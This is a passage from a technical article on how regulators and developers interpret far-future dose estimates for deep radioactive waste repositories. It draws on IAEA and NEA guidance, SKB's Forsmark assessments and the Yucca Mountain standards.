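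Nothing guarantees that the hazard falls fast enough to make up for the growing uncertainty. NEA wrote only that the one partly offsets the other. With invented numbers, the result could look like this:

| | 10,000 years after closure | 500,000 years after closure |
|---|---|---|
| Central estimate of the dose | 0.01 mSv a year | 0.002 mSv a year |
| Uncertainty either way | factor of 10 | factor of 500 |
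| Lowest plausible dose | 0.001 mSv a year | 0.000004 mSv a year |
| Highest plausible dose | 0.1 mSv a year | 1 mSv a year |

Between year 10,000 and year 500,000, the central dose estimate falls to a fifth of its initial value, but the highest plausible dose rises above the constraint. A regulator who looked only at the top of the range would approve the repository for the earlier date and reject it for the later one, even though the waste had become less dangerous.

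A wide range of dose estimates can result from a good design. If waste leaked from a shallow trench within decades, analysts could estimate the doses fairly well, because they would know the climate, the crops and the people. They don't know these things for the distant future, and NEA pointed out that isolating and containing the waste by its nature postpones possible exposures until then.

### Three periods and the case against a cut-off

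In 1991, expert committees of the NEA and the IAEA published the collective opinion *Disposal of Radioactive Waste: Can Long-Term Safety Be Evaluated?* Experts working with the European Commission endorsed it, and the British government welcomed it in a written answer printed in the UK Parliament's *Radioactive waste*. According to the answer, the opinion concluded that methods were already available to adequately evaluate the possible long-term radiological effects of a carefully designed disposal system.

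This sounds confident, but the opinion also described the calculated long-term consequences as "indicators of safety that can be compared with criteria". The two statements are compatible if "adequately" means well enough to decide whether to build the repository. A developer may be able to show that doses stay low under a wide range of assumptions without knowing which assumptions will hold.

The IAEA took up the phrase in its 1994 report, the first from a group it had set up to discuss contentious questions about waste disposal. The group divided the future into three periods, with boundaries at about 10,000 and 1,000,000 years, and stressed that these dates were only indicative.

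For the first 10,000 years, the group thought it reasonable to calculate doses and risks and base the safety case mainly on them. Deep rock in a tectonically stable area should hardly change in that time. The group also expected the surface to remain broadly similar, because people have shaped it through farming for about 10,000 years and will probably want to keep it suitable for farming. For accidental drilling, it recommended assuming technology at least as good as today's. People with worse technology would find the waste harder to reach, and people with better technology would probably know more about the danger. Even for this period, the group regarded the results as general indications of the repository's performance rather than accurate predictions.

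Between 10,000 and 1,000,000 years, the climate is likely to pass through ice ages, and the sea could fall by as much as 140 metres, which might leave a coastal site far inland. Major changes deep in the rock remain unlikely, but the range of possible landscapes and ways of life is too wide for reliable modelling. The group advised analysts to simplify this part of the calculation by assuming present-day communities and conditions. It called the results illustrative and put the word "doses" in quotation marks. It recommended giving a larger role to comparisons with natural radioactivity, which need fewer assumptions about people.

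The group gave little credibility to assessments of the whole system beyond a million years. By about ten million years, even geological predictions have little scientific basis because of mountain building, continental drift and massive erosion.

Regulators could respond by setting a date after which developers no longer have to assess safety. The group argued against such a cut-off while doses or other indicators are still rising. Radioactivity from a deep repository may take much longer than 10,000 years to reach the surface, so a cut-off could make the hazard look smaller than it is. In NDA's calculation for a faulty container, the container failed no earlier than 50,000 years after closure, so an assessment that stopped at 10,000 years would have shown no dose. A cut-off would also conflict with the principle that people deserve the same protection whenever they live. It could also reward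 a developer for delaying a leak until just after the set date, even if the leak was no smaller.

The case against a cut-off is strong for the first few hundred thousand years, but if the calculated dose is still rising after a million, the principle of equal protection requires the analyst to continue even though the group considered the results hardly credible. NEA gave more weight to the science in 2004, reporting a growing consensus that calculations should stop when analysts can no longer justify their models and data, or that the safety case should at least acknowledge when that happens. Some cut-off was inevitable, if only for practical reasons, but developers could still offer other arguments for safety after it.

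By 2009, according to NEA, recent assessments covered periods from 10,000 to 100 million years, and a million years was becoming a common choice. National rules also differed. NEA advised weighing the growing uncertainty against the falling hazard, the date of the peak dose, the need to include slow processes, and public concerns. It warned that ending an assessment too early could hide information that would help improve the design.

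The period an assessment covers is partly a matter of custom. Assessments of sites for chemically toxic waste typically cover tens or occasionally hundreds of years, although some of that waste stays toxic forever. NEA found it paradoxical that assessments for radioactive waste, which decays, cover much longer periods. Assessors seem to have taken a timescale from its half-lives, which permanently toxic waste doesn't have.

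### What the IAEA requires

The IAEA's current safety requirements for disposal (SSR-5, 2011) set no date at which dose criteria stop applying. The developer has to provide reasonable assurance that long-term doses and risks will not exceed the constraints. The IAEA accepts that future doses can only be estimated and that the uncertainty grows with time. It warns that, far enough ahead, the estimates may be too uncertain for regulators to base decisions on the criteria.

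The requirements describe estimates of dose and risk from escaping radionuclides as "indicators of the protection of people". An appendix adds that analysts can still make these estimates for very long periods and compare them with the criteria.

These provisions are not fully consistent. The limit of 1 mSv a year for all planned sources applies to the future with no end date, but the warning about uncertainty implies that, far enough ahead, nobody can tell whether the limit will be met. The IAEA deals with this in the appendix by asking for reasonable assurance only for as long as the results can be interpreted meaningfully. It does not say how wide a range of results has to be before it stops being meaningful. This lets a regulator look further ahead at a site in stable clay than at one near a volcano, but two regulators could also disagree about the same results.

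Because calculated doses become less reliable further into the future, the IAEA does not accept a repository on the basis of those doses alone. According to paragraph A.11 of the appendix, a calculated dose below the constraint is not enough for acceptance, because protection must also be optimised. Suppose a developer can choose between two tunnel layouts that cost the same and are equally safe for workers, one with a calculated dose of 0.1 mSv a year and the other with 0.02 mSv a year. Both meet the constraint, but a developer who chose the first without a good reason would not have optimised protection.

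The IAEA considers protection optimised if sound engineering and management are in place and three conditions hold, of which only the second compares a dose with a number. First, the developer must have considered at each step how the design options affect long-term safety. Second, there must be reasonable assurance that doses from the expected evolution of the site stay below the dose constraint. Third, the choice of site and design must have made events that could cause higher doses as unlikely as reasonably possible.

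Paragraph A.11 also works in the other direction. If the dose could exceed the constraint in some unlikely circumstances, the regulator need not reject the safety case. Suppose that an earthquake breaks several containers and exposes people to 2 mSv a year, but that the chance of anyone receiving this dose in a given year is only 1 in 1,000. At 5% per sievert, the risk is

0.002 Sv × 0.05 per Sv × 0.001 = 10⁻⁷ a year

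This risk is a hundredth of the risk constraint. Rejecting the site because of the 2 mSv dose would ignore how unlikely that dose is. The IAEA also suggests comparing such doses with those from natural radionuclides. The 2 mSv dose would be less than the worldwide average from natural sources, about 3 mSv a year.

The same paragraph also mentions that, over very long periods, dose estimates may exceed the constraint simply because the uncertainties have grown, as in the table above. It is harder to be lenient in this case, because a developer who has studied the site badly will also have a wide range of results. Excusing a high dose because the range is wide would reward poor site studies.

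The appendix contains a partial answer. The IAEA says comparisons with the constraints need caution because of irreducible uncertainties, which no measure can remove, such as what people will eat in 200,000 years. Doubt about a fracture that the developer could have surveyed is reducible, and it should count against the safety case. The regulator also has to consider the quality of the design and of the assessment. This approach works only if the regulator can tell the two kinds of doubt apart, which is difficult for processes that scientists only partly understand.

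The IAEA also publishes safety guides, which recommend ways of meeting its requirements but allow equivalent alternatives. *Geological Disposal Facilities for Radioactive Waste* (SSG-14) applies the requirements to deep repositories. *The Safety Case and Safety Assessment for the Disposal of Radioactive Waste* (SSG-23, 2012) covers how to prepare the safety case for all kinds of disposal facility. SSR-5 defers to SSG-23 on which methods a developer may use to assess effects after closure and show compliance with national dose or risk constraints.

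In 2026, GlobalSpec's catalogue of standards still listed the IAEA's 2011 requirements as current. The IAEA is revising its requirements for managing waste before disposal, according to *Predisposal Management of Radioactive Waste* by GRS, a German nuclear safety organisation that follows the drafts. That revision covers processing, storage and transport, and does not change how to read doses from a closed repository.

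### Agreeing on what nobody can know

Nobody can find out what people will eat in 100,000 years, so specialists usually agree on what to assume and call this a stylised assumption. The IAEA asks analysts to assume that people will live near the repository and make some use of local resources that may contain radionuclides from it. It describes the behaviour in the models as an "arbitrary representation", often based on present habits.

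According to NEA, analysts generally assume that people will have today's nutritional needs and metabolism, and they leave out advances in science and technology. They calculate doses for several "credible illustrations", which may differ in climate, farming and the routes by which radioactivity reaches people. NEA reported in 2004 that regulators in Finland and the United States prescribed the minimum set of exposure routes, human actions and disruptive events that a developer had to consider. In most other countries, the developer chose them or discussed the choice with the regulator.

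It matters who chooses the assumptions behind a dose estimate. In the worked example about iodine, the same leak gave 0.0066 mSv a year in a large body of water and 0.66 mSv a year in a small one. A developer who could choose the body of water after seeing the results could pick one that met the dose criterion. A regulator can prevent this by fixing the assumptions in advance, but must then make sure they suit the site.

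The most ambitious version of this idea was to standardise the whole biosphere. In its 1994 report, the IAEA described a "reference biosphere" as a standard way of modelling how radionuclides reach people in the future. Analysts would no longer have to speculate about future landscapes, and could focus on how the rock performs when comparing disposal options.

A single standard biosphere turned out to be impractical. *Safety assessments undertaken using the BIOMASS methodology* (Lindborg, Brown and colleagues, 2022) recounts how an international working group considered the idea between 1991 and 1996 but concluded that a biosphere model has to suit the particular assessment. The group instead proposed a standard method for constructing biospheres. The IAEA developed the method further in its BIOMASS project from 1996 to 2001, and specialists updated it between 2016 and 2019.

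The method starts with the purpose of the assessment, the period it covers, the results it should produce and the assumptions about society. Analysts then describe the environment that the radionuclides would enter, identify the groups of people who could be exposed there, and model how the radionuclides would reach them. They record and justify their simplifications at each step, and repeat the process as they learn more about the site. Lindborg and colleagues acknowledge that the initial assumptions can involve social value judgements as well as technical ones, and that developers may need to consult more widely on whether those assumptions are acceptable.

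Future habits are unpredictable, but the environment limits what they can be. If the ground is permanently frozen and the groundwater doesn't flow, nobody can draw water from a well, so modellers have to assume that people use surface water. In a very dry climate, a well may be the only source. The Swedish waste company SKB estimates how many people a contaminated area could support from the amount of food it can produce. If a former lake bed can feed only two people, modellers cannot assume that a whole village lives entirely on food grown there.

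The update also gives the biosphere model a larger role. Analysts used to treat it as a "measuring stick" that converted an amount of radioactivity into a dose. Lindborg and colleagues want it to draw on the same understanding of the site as the models of the rock and groundwater, because a change in climate can affect all of them. This makes the model more realistic physically, but the people in it remain hypothetical, and Lindborg and colleagues still describe the exposures as indicative.

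Stylised assumptions make results comparable because both sides of a comparison contain the same unknowns. The dose through a well is D = (H / F) × r, where r is the activity arriving each year, F the flow of groundwater and H the dose per unit of concentration, which depends on people's habits. If designs A and B release the same radionuclide into the same water and the analyst assumes the same habits, then

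D_A / D_B = r_A / r_B

H and F cancel out, so if design A releases twice as much iodine as design B, its dose is twice as high, whether people drink from a lake or a small aquifer. Official fuel-consumption tests work similarly. Every car follows the same driving cycle, so buyers can compare results even though hardly anyone drives exactly like that.

Two doses calculated with the same assumptions can both be wrong. If the assumed flow of groundwater is a hundred times too high, both doses are a hundred times too low, but their ratio is unchanged and so does not reveal the error. Such errors do not cancel out of the ratio when the designs release different radionuclides or contaminate different water. For this reason, NEA advised caution in comparing doses between countries, whose assumptions may differ greatly in origin and in how pessimistic they are. The move towards site-specific biospheres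 improves the assessment of each site but makes such comparisons harder.

According to NEA, participants in the 2002 workshop suggested also using stylised assumptions for the distant future of the rock. This would avoid speculation about a time when the waste is much less hazardous, but NEA said it was unclear whether regulators would accept it. Regulators have good reason to hesitate. The developer chooses the rock and claims that it will protect people, so assuming by agreement that the rock stays stable would assume much of what the safety case is supposed to show. An agreed assumption about the diet of future generations, which nobody chooses, still leaves the developer's claim open to testing.

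Many calculations that continue to the peak dose assume that the rock remains stable. The NEA advised giving their results less weight once that assumption becomes questionable.

### Centuries for harm, no date for uncertainty

The IAEA starts from ICRP's recommendations, and both bodies warn against treating far-future doses as predictions. ICRP's limit of several hundred years mainly reflects uncertainty about the harm a given dose would do, whereas the IAEA's warning is mainly about uncertainty in the size of the dose. The IAEA sets no fixed date because this uncertainty depends on the site, the design and the quality of the evidence.

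Uncertainty about the dose and uncertainty about the harm it would do can each occur without the other. People who kept measuring the doses from a repository for 5,000 years would know the dose but perhaps not the harm. If nobody recorded what went into an old waste trench, the dose it will cause in 30 years may be very uncertain, although doctors would have a good idea of what any particular dose would do.

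The two problems also call for different remedies. Developers can make the dose less uncertain by surveying the site more thoroughly, choosing simpler geology or using containers that outlast the hot period. These measures would not show how sensitive people will be to radiation in 100,000 years, so assessments by convention use stylised assumptions about metabolism and medicine, as they do about diet.

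ICRP and the IAEA also differ on when a dose becomes an indicator. ICRP says this happens after several hundred years, when the link between dose and health becomes too weak. The IAEA uses the word for all estimates of dose and risk from the future movement of radionuclides out of a repository, without naming a starting date. An estimate for people living 100 years after closure is therefore already an indicator for the IAEA, but under ICRP's approach it can still serve as a rough measure of harm.

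## What an indicator can support: comparing designs, meeting a yardstick, testing robustness

Developers and regulators use far-future doses as indicators to rank repository designs and to check a design against a fixed figure, such as 0.3 mSv a year. They also model the failure of parts of the repository to see how far the dose rises.

Ranking designs by dose is valid if everything the analyst doesn't know changes each design's dose by the same factor. Checking a dose against a fixed figure is valid only under assumptions about people and landscape that were agreed before the results were known. A robustness test, in which analysts assume that parts of the system fail, is valid if the model still describes the remaining parts correctly.

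### Ranking designs that leak the same radionuclide

The calculated dose from one radionuclide is

D = R × b

where R is the number of becquerels that reach the biosphere each year and b is the yearly dose per unit of release, which covers dilution, crops, diet and the human body. As in the earlier comparison of two designs with the same well, b cancels if designs A and B release the same radionuclide at the same place and time.

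Suppose design A releases 10⁷ Bq of iodine-129 a year and design B releases 2 × 10⁶ Bq. The dose from A is then five times the dose from B for any value of b.

SKB's *Post-closure safety for the final repository for spent nuclear fuel at Forsmark* (2022) lists real values of b for the Swedish site where the company plans to bury about 6,000 copper containers of spent fuel. For iodine-129, b is 6.46 × 10⁻¹⁰ Sv a year per Bq a year if the whole release reaches the part of the landscape where it does most harm. In that scenario, people farm a drained wetland where radionuclides have built up, and they and their animals drink from a contaminated well. If the release spreads over the landscape, b is 5.96 × 10⁻¹¹. Designs A and B give 6.5 and 1.3 mSv a year with the higher value, and 0.60 and 0.12 mSv with the lower. The doses differ by a factor of 11 between the two scenarios, but A's dose is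 five times B's in both.

The timing matters because b depends on the climate. If A leaked mostly in a warm period and B mostly under permafrost, b would not cancel. In most of its calculations, SKB avoids this problem by using the temperate-climate values, which are the highest, for the whole million years.

This argument removes only the uncertainty that comes from not knowing b. Suppose the analyst knows each release only to within a factor of 3 either way. If the two errors are independent, the ratio of the releases is uncertain by a factor of 3^√2, or about 4.7, so the true ratio could be anywhere from about 1 to 24. Errors that both designs share, such as a mistake about groundwater flow in the same rock, partly cancel, but errors about a new kind of container that only one design uses do not.

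A ranking also doesn't show how large the doses are. Design A may give five times the dose of design B while both doses are too small to matter.

### Ranking designs that leak different radionuclides

Real repositories release many radionuclides, so the dose is a sum:

D = R₁b₁ + R₂b₂ + R₃b₃ + …

If designs A and B release radionuclides to the same place and B releases less of each one, B gives the lower dose whatever the values of b. If B releases less of some and more of others, the ranking depends on b.

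Suppose that B releases 2 × 10⁶ Bq a year of radium-226 instead of iodine-129, and A is unchanged. B is then the worse design if b for radium is more than five times b for iodine. The table compares the two designs under different assumptions. Two rows use SKB's values for Forsmark, and two use standard dose factors for swallowed radionuclides. The other row uses the Finnish regulator STUK's ceilings on releases, which SKB reproduces: 0.1 billion Bq a year for iodine-129 and 0.03 billion for radium-226.

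| Assumption | b for radium ÷ b for iodine | Dose from A ÷ dose from B |
|---|---|---|
| Forsmark, whole release to the worst place | 0.006 | 860 |
| Forsmark, release spread over the landscape | 0.023 | 210 |
| People only drink the water | 2.5 | 2.0 |
| STUK's release ceilings | 3.3 | 1.5 |
| People only drink the water, which also contains equal activities of lead-210 and polonium-210, formed as radium decays | 20 | 0.25 |

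Design A ranges from 860 times worse than B to four times better. The last row is extreme, because lead and polonium usually move through rock less easily than radium, but the middle rows are already close to the point where the ranking changes.

Without knowing b, an analyst can still report the threshold of 5 as a result, and geochemists and radiation specialists can discuss whether the ratio could plausibly exceed it at a particular site. If they agree that radium could never be more than twice as harmful as iodine per becquerel released, the ranking stands. If they can't agree, the calculated doses give no reason to prefer either design.

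### How pessimism can hide a difference

Assessors often choose assumptions that probably overstate the dose. This is sensible for showing that a design stays below a dose limit, because a design that passes on pessimistic assumptions would also pass on realistic ones. But the same assumptions can distort a comparison between designs.

Some pessimistic assumptions don't affect a comparison between designs. If an analyst doubles everybody's water intake, both doses double and their ratio stays the same. But leaving a protective feature out of the model can hide a difference between designs. Each container at Forsmark has a cast-iron insert inside the copper. In its corrosion calculations, SKB leaves out the time water would need to get through the iron, because this time is difficult to estimate. A comparison of a thick insert with a thin one using that model would show no difference in the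 time of failure, even if the thick one lasted thousands of years longer.

A pessimistic assumption can also hide a difference between designs. Suppose two designs give doses of 0.10 and 0.02 mSv a year. If the analyst then assumes a badly sealed shaft that adds 1 mSv a year to both, the doses become 1.10 and 1.02 mSv a year, and the fivefold difference shrinks to 8%.

Pessimism that affects only one radionuclide is worse, because it can reverse a ranking of designs. Ordinary, stable iodine in the environment would dilute iodine-129 and reduce how much of it people absorb, but SKB's biosphere models leave this out, which favours designs that leak radionuclides other than iodine-129. In its corrosion scenario, SKB also assumes that thorium stays close to the failed container, where it keeps producing radium. This increases the release of radium, which often contributes most to the dose.

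According to SKB's record, an international review team organised by NEA raised this problem with the company in February 2012. The team asked whether best-estimate assumptions would change which radionuclides dominated the dose, or the relative importance of the clay, the copper, the fuel and the rock. The answer matters for design because a developer who relies on pessimistic results may spend money improving the wrong barrier. The obvious remedy is to calculate the dose twice, using pessimistic assumptions to set an upper bound and the most realistic assumptions possible to compare designs.

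### Choosing copper and choosing holes

Swedish law requires an applicant to address whether its repository uses the best available technique. SKB therefore calculated doses for some alternatives to its design. The doses are so small that SKB gives them in microsieverts (µSv), or thousandths of a millisievert. Each is an average over many runs of the model, taken at its highest value within a million years.

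The reference design has a copper shell 50 mm thick, and its dose from corroded containers peaks at 0.18 µSv a year. With 25 mm of copper the peak is 0.36 µSv, and with 100 mm it is 0.078 µSv. The dose closely follows the number of containers that fail. On average, 0.22 of the 6,000 containers fail within a million years with 25 mm of copper, and 0.044 with 100 mm.

The company also varied the rules for which holes in the tunnel floor may receive a container. One rule excludes holes crossed by a fracture that also cuts right round the tunnel, and the other excludes holes crossed by a long, highly permeable fracture. Without the second rule, the dose rises to 0.71 µSv. Without either rule, an average of 3.7 containers fail and the dose rises to 12 µSv, 67 times the dose from the reference design.

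This comparison is a good use of calculated doses because the site and the biosphere factors are the same throughout, so doubts about future farming hardly affect it. It is also useful in practice, since it shows that avoiding wet holes matters far more than doubling the copper. But the result depends on the models of groundwater flow and corrosion, and errors in those don't cancel out, because the models determine how many containers fail.

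The ranking does not determine how thick the copper should be. Making it 100 mm thick would reduce the peak dose by another 0.1 µSv a year, about a ten-thousandth of the typical background dose in Sweden, but would require roughly twice as much copper for every container. Optimisation means weighing such gains against cost, worker safety and the difficulty of making and handling the containers. ICRP and the IAEA both treat this weighing as essentially qualitative.

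Developers have to make most improvements to a repository's design early. Weiss and colleagues pointed out in their draft that very little can improve the engineered parts once the waste is in place. At Forsmark, engineers can cheaply reject a wet hole when they find it. After they have filled it and sealed the tunnel, they would have to dig back through the tunnel to reach it.

### Holding a dose against a fixed figure

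When an analyst compares a calculated dose with the ceiling of 0.3 mSv a year, the factor b stays in the calculation because the ceiling is a dose, not another release. With SKB's two values of b, a hypothetical leak of 10⁶ Bq of iodine-129 a year gives 0.65 mSv a year if all of it reaches the worst part of the landscape, and 0.06 mSv if it spreads out. The repository therefore passes or fails only under the agreed conventions, such as a site-specific biosphere, as with the large and small bodies of water in the earlier example.

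The conventions used to calculate a dose have to match the dose constraint. The constraint applies to the representative person, so an analyst must not compare it with the average dose in a whole city, which might be a thousandth of the dose to the few families who use a contaminated well. Analysts also have to choose the conventions for reasons independent of the result. SKB assigns a leak from a few containers to the worst place in the landscape, but it spreads out a leak from all 6,000 because that leak would reach the surface in many places. The rule is debatable, but it is based on where the water comes up rather than on the dose it produces.

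The size of the margin matters too. The dose that corresponds to the Swedish regulator's risk limit is about 14 µSv a year, much stricter than 0.3 mSv. SKB's central result for corrosion, 0.18 µSv, is below that 14 µSv by a factor of almost 80. Replacing one landscape with the other changes the dose from iodine by a factor of 11. A change of that size would not push SKB's result over the limit, but it could do so for a design that passed by a factor of 2.

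Some yardsticks don't require the developer to make assumptions about future people. STUK's ceilings, for example, apply to releases in becquerels. The developer divides each release by its ceiling and shows that the fractions add up to less than one. By this test, design A in the earlier example scores 0.10 and the version of design B that leaks radium scores 0.07. STUK had to judge how harmful a becquerel of each radionuclide is when it set the ceilings, and it did so partly from possible future biospheres around Olkiluoto and partly from natural flows of radioactivity. Having STUK make this judgment instead of the developer doesn't make it any more certain.

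A comparison with nature can remove b. Groundwater at Forsmark already carries radium-226 to the surface, and SKB calculated that the repository would add about a hundredth of that natural flow. Both flows consist of the same radionuclide in the same area, so b cancels just as it does between two designs. Such comparisons don't work for iodine-129, because there is very little of it in nature.

### Removing barriers on purpose

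A low dose in the expected scenario may depend on a single barrier that works extremely well. To find out, analysts remove that barrier from the model and recalculate the dose. They can do this even if they don't believe the barrier could disappear, and they don't multiply the result by a probability.

In SR-Site, the safety assessment supporting its 2011 licence application, SKB modelled the repository with barriers removed, singly and in combination. These calculations assume hypothetical defects in every hole or every container. The 2022 update repeats them with little change. The background dose in the table is about 1 mSv a year.

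| What SKB removed | Dose in the first 10,000 years | Dose after 10,000 years |
|---|---|---|
| Part of the clay in every hole | None, because the first container fails after almost 50,000 years | Below 0.0003 mSv a year |
| All containers, by a large hole in each | At most about the background | Less than 0.14 mSv a year |
| All containers and part of the clay | Comparable to the background | Less than 0.14 mSv a year |
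| All containers, part of the clay, and the rock's ability to hold back radionuclides | Around 100 mSv a year in the first 1,000 years | Comparable to the background |

In another case, SKB kept the clay but assumed that the fuel in the damaged containers dissolved within 100 years. The dose then still exceeded the background after 10,000 years. SKB compared this with the case of damaged containers alone and concluded that the fuel's slow dissolution contributes considerably to containment for more than 100,000 years.

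Once the containers have failed, losing the clay hardly changes the total long-term dose. The clay still matters because its main task is to protect the copper, which this test assumes is already gone. It also holds back plutonium and other radionuclides that contribute little to the total. When either of two barriers would be enough on its own, removing them one at a time can make both look useless, and their effect appears only when both are removed. SKB's combined cases are therefore more informative than the single ones.

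Where the table refers to the rock, SKB's tests removed only its ability to trap radionuclides. They kept the slow groundwater flow, the favourable chemistry and the tunnel fill, and only about one hole in six was connected to a water-bearing fracture. SKB credits the flow and chemistry with substantial protection, so the calculations show how much the repository can lose while the water stays slow, but not what would happen if it flowed ten times faster.

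### What happens if every container fails at the start

For the 2022 update, SKB added a less extreme set of calculations. These again assumed that all 6,000 containers were defective from the beginning, but modelled the rest more realistically. Water takes 1,000 years to form a continuous path to the fuel. By then, a tenth of the containers no longer slow the release at all, and the others reach that state 10,000 years after the start. The clay stays intact. The model also includes the land rising and lakes forming and disappearing.

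The dose peaks after about 15,000 years at 32.8 µSv a year, nearly all of it from iodine-129. This is a little more than twice the Swedish yardstick of 14 µSv and about 3% of the background dose. The peak is the same if erosion gradually removes the clay, but rises to 66 µSv if the clay disappears from every hole after 20,000 years. Two other models of how the fractures connect give peaks of 43 and 53 µSv.

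The worst result came from assuming that none of the containers slowed the release once water reached the fuel. The dose peaked at 216 µSv after about 2,500 years, mostly from carbon-14, which people take in by eating fish. That peak is 15 times the yardstick and about a fifth of the background, and it lasts a few hundred years.

The company concludes that about half of the containers could fail at the start without breaking the risk criterion. The dose would be 32.8 µSv if all of them failed, and the criterion corresponds to 14 µSv, so the exact share is 43%, or about 2,600 containers. The company also acknowledges that strict compliance requires the containers to work.

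The yardstick of 14 applies to futures that have some chance of happening, weighted by their probability. Nobody expects every container to fail at once, so a regulator should not reject the repository because 32.8 is more than 14. The figures 32.8 and 0.18 come from different models of the landscape, so b does not cancel when one is divided by the other, and it is not safe to conclude from the ratio that the containers reduce the dose 180 times.

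The test is valuable because it does not depend on why the containers fail, and experts have disagreed about the possible causes at Forsmark. In 2019 Bo Strömberg of the Swedish regulator SSM wrote that detailed assessment shows a small probability of failure, either by corrosion after the clay has gone or in a large earthquake. During the regulator's review, others proposed further ways for containers to fail. The calculation with 6,000 failed containers would cover these too, provided that the same cause did not also damage the clay, the fuel or the rock. An earthquake or an unforeseen change in the groundwater might damage several barriers at once, and a model that removes one barrier and leaves the others in perfect condition misses this.

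SSM hired consultants to rebuild SKB's barrier calculations. *Reproduction of SKB's canister failure calculations* (2014) gives the purpose as gaining insight into all the assumptions, models and parameter values behind them. SSM published a second attempt as *Further reproduction of SKB's calculation cases* (2014). SKB also checked its own corrosion results with much simpler formulas, and the peak doses agreed to within a factor of 1.5. Such checks can reveal a programming error or an assumption that the developer forgot to mention, but not a mistake in data that both calculations use.

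### Drilling into the waste

The purest case of a stylised test is inadvertent human intrusion, in which somebody drills into the repository without knowing it is there. Nobody can estimate how often this will happen, what equipment the drillers will use or what they will do with the material they bring up, so the analyst has to invent these details. The IAEA counts an action as human intrusion only if it directly disturbs the waste, the engineered barriers or the contaminated ground next to them.

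Other human activity near a repository is easier to model because it acts through the groundwater. SKB calculated how damming water nearby would affect SFR, its repository for less hazardous operational waste. The highest dose would rise from 0.0056 to 0.012 mSv a year if groundwater flowed four times faster, and to 0.019 mSv if it flowed ten times faster. The barriers stay in place and the dose rises more slowly than the flow, so the result gives some information about the design. When a drill goes straight through a container, there are no barriers left to test, and the dose depends mainly on how much waste comes up and who handles it.

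This is why intrusion has its own dose levels. In Publication 81, ICRP took them from its advice on existing contamination. Below about 10 mSv a year, action to reduce people's exposure is unlikely to be justified, and above about 100 mSv it almost always is. If intrusion could expose people living near the site to doses above the upper level, the developer should make reasonable efforts to reduce its likelihood or harm. The IAEA's levels of 1 and 20 mSv are much stricter. Under its rules, the developer should make reasonable efforts in the design if the calculated dose is 5 mSv, which is below ICRP's lower level. If the dose is 30 mSv, which is between ICRP's two levels, the developer should consider another way to dispose of the waste.

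At the higher doses, the IAEA suggests putting the waste below the surface or separating out the radionuclides responsible. The first option helps with waste meant for a shallow trench, but not with spent fuel that is already due to be buried 500 metres down. The second would mean reprocessing the fuel, which exposes workers now to protect future people who may never drill into the repository.

Both sets of levels concern people who live around the site, not the drillers. A driller who handled a piece of spent fuel could receive a very high dose. Any design that concentrates the waste carries this risk, which Weiss and colleagues called an "inescapable consequence" of the decision to concentrate it. The dose to the driller is therefore almost no help in judging whether one deep repository is better than another.

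Intrusion calculations can still help compare designs, but the result depends on the choice of indicator. Suppose one design puts the fuel into 6,000 containers, and another puts half as much into each of 12,000, with the same spacing between them. A borehole that hits a container brings up a fixed fraction of its contents, so the dose from a hit is half as large in the second design. A hit is also twice as likely, because there are twice as many containers. The rate at which future people will drill is unknown, but it is the same for both designs and cancels out of the comparison. The second design therefore halves the dose from a hit but leaves the risk unchanged, so it is better only if the regulator compares doses.

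## How national regulators use far-future doses

A regulator must decide whether a developer may build a repository, so the national rules must give the calculated dose some legal effect. If the dose for a distant date exceeds the national figure, the rules can forbid the repository, require the developer to explain the result, or treat it as one piece of information among many. Governments have chosen different approaches, and the United States has changed its approach over time.

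Regulators can enforce a dose limit without treating the calculated dose as a prediction. Governments can tax cars by their official fuel consumption even though few drivers match it. A dose limit for the year 500,000 can work the same way if the rules specify what the developer must assume.

### Yucca Mountain and the 10,000-year limit

The US government chose Yucca Mountain, a ridge of volcanic tuff in Nevada, for spent fuel and other highly radioactive waste. In 1992 Congress told the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) to write a radiation standard for this one site and to base it on advice from the National Academy of Sciences. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which decides on the licence, has to keep its rules consistent with EPA's.

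According to EPA's summary, the Academy's panel advised in 1995 that the standard should limit people's exposure at the time of peak risk, whenever that comes. The panel thought the area's geology would stay stable enough for about a million years to allow such calculations, and it saw no scientific reason to stop at 10,000 years. But according to the Congressional Research Service's *EPA's Final Health and Safety Standard for Yucca Mountain*, the panel found no scientific basis for predicting human behaviour thousands of years ahead. It therefore wanted the government to settle the assumptions about future people through public rulemaking.

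EPA did not follow the advice on timing. EPA's *Public Health and Environmental Radiation Protection Standards for Yucca Mountain, NV* (2001) set a limit of 0.15 mSv a year for the first 10,000 years. The Department of Energy, which was developing the repository, also had to calculate the peak dose after that period and publish it in its environmental impact statement as an indicator of the repository's long-term performance. No limit applied to this later dose, so its size had no legal effect.

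EPA chose this arrangement partly because it thought the uncertainties over hundreds of thousands of years were too large for NRC to base a licensing decision on the results. NRC decides such cases in formal hearings, where opponents can attack every assumption, and assumptions about the distant future are easy to attack. EPA also wanted to be consistent with the 10,000-year period it already used for some chemically hazardous waste and for other long-lived radioactive waste, including the weapons-production waste that the government buries in salt in New Mexico. The Academy's panel had conceded that choosing a period involved policy as well as science, and EPA took this as permission to make its own choice. It kept the later calculation because the public and decision-makers could still learn something from it, such as whether doses would rise steeply soon after the limit expired.

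The last point was also the rule's weakness. The Department of Energy planned to use corrosion-resistant alloy containers that it expected to last well beyond 10,000 years. The limit therefore applied only while little would leak, and ended before the period when the repository was most likely to expose people. The IAEA had this situation in mind when it argued against cut-offs.

### The 2004 ruling and the two-stage standard

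Nevada, which opposed the repository, and several environmental groups sued. In July 2004 a federal appeals court (D.C. Circuit, 2004) struck down the 10,000-year period because it was not "based upon and consistent with" the Academy's recommendations, and the 1992 law required it to be. The court also struck down the matching part of NRC's rule. NRC notes that the court upheld both sets of rules on every other issue.

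The judges only enforced the wording of a law that tied EPA to one panel's advice. They did not find that EPA's standard failed to protect people, and they did not decide whether a dose estimate for the year 300,000 is reliable enough to base a licensing decision on. If Congress had asked EPA only to consider the panel's advice, the agency might well have kept its non-binding indicator.

For the period between 10,000 and 1 million years, EPA first proposed a limit of 3.5 mSv a year, more than 23 times the limit for the earlier period. It justified this figure by comparing it with natural radiation. It estimated that people near Yucca Mountain received about 3.5 mSv a year from natural sources and people in Colorado about 7 mSv, so even at the limit, someone living near the repository would receive no more in total than a typical person in Colorado. But Coloradans do not receive their extra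 dose from other people's waste, and the same argument would justify a good deal of avoidable pollution.

The final rule, EPA (2008), lowered the later limit to 1 mSv a year. At 5% harm per sievert, the three figures compare as follows:

| | Dose | Yearly risk at 5% per sievert |
|---|---|---|
| Limit for the first 10,000 years | 0.15 mSv a year | 1 in 133,000 |
| Limit after 10,000 years, as first proposed | 3.5 mSv a year | 1 in 5,700 |
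| Limit after 10,000 years, in the final rule | 1 mSv a year | 1 in 20,000 |

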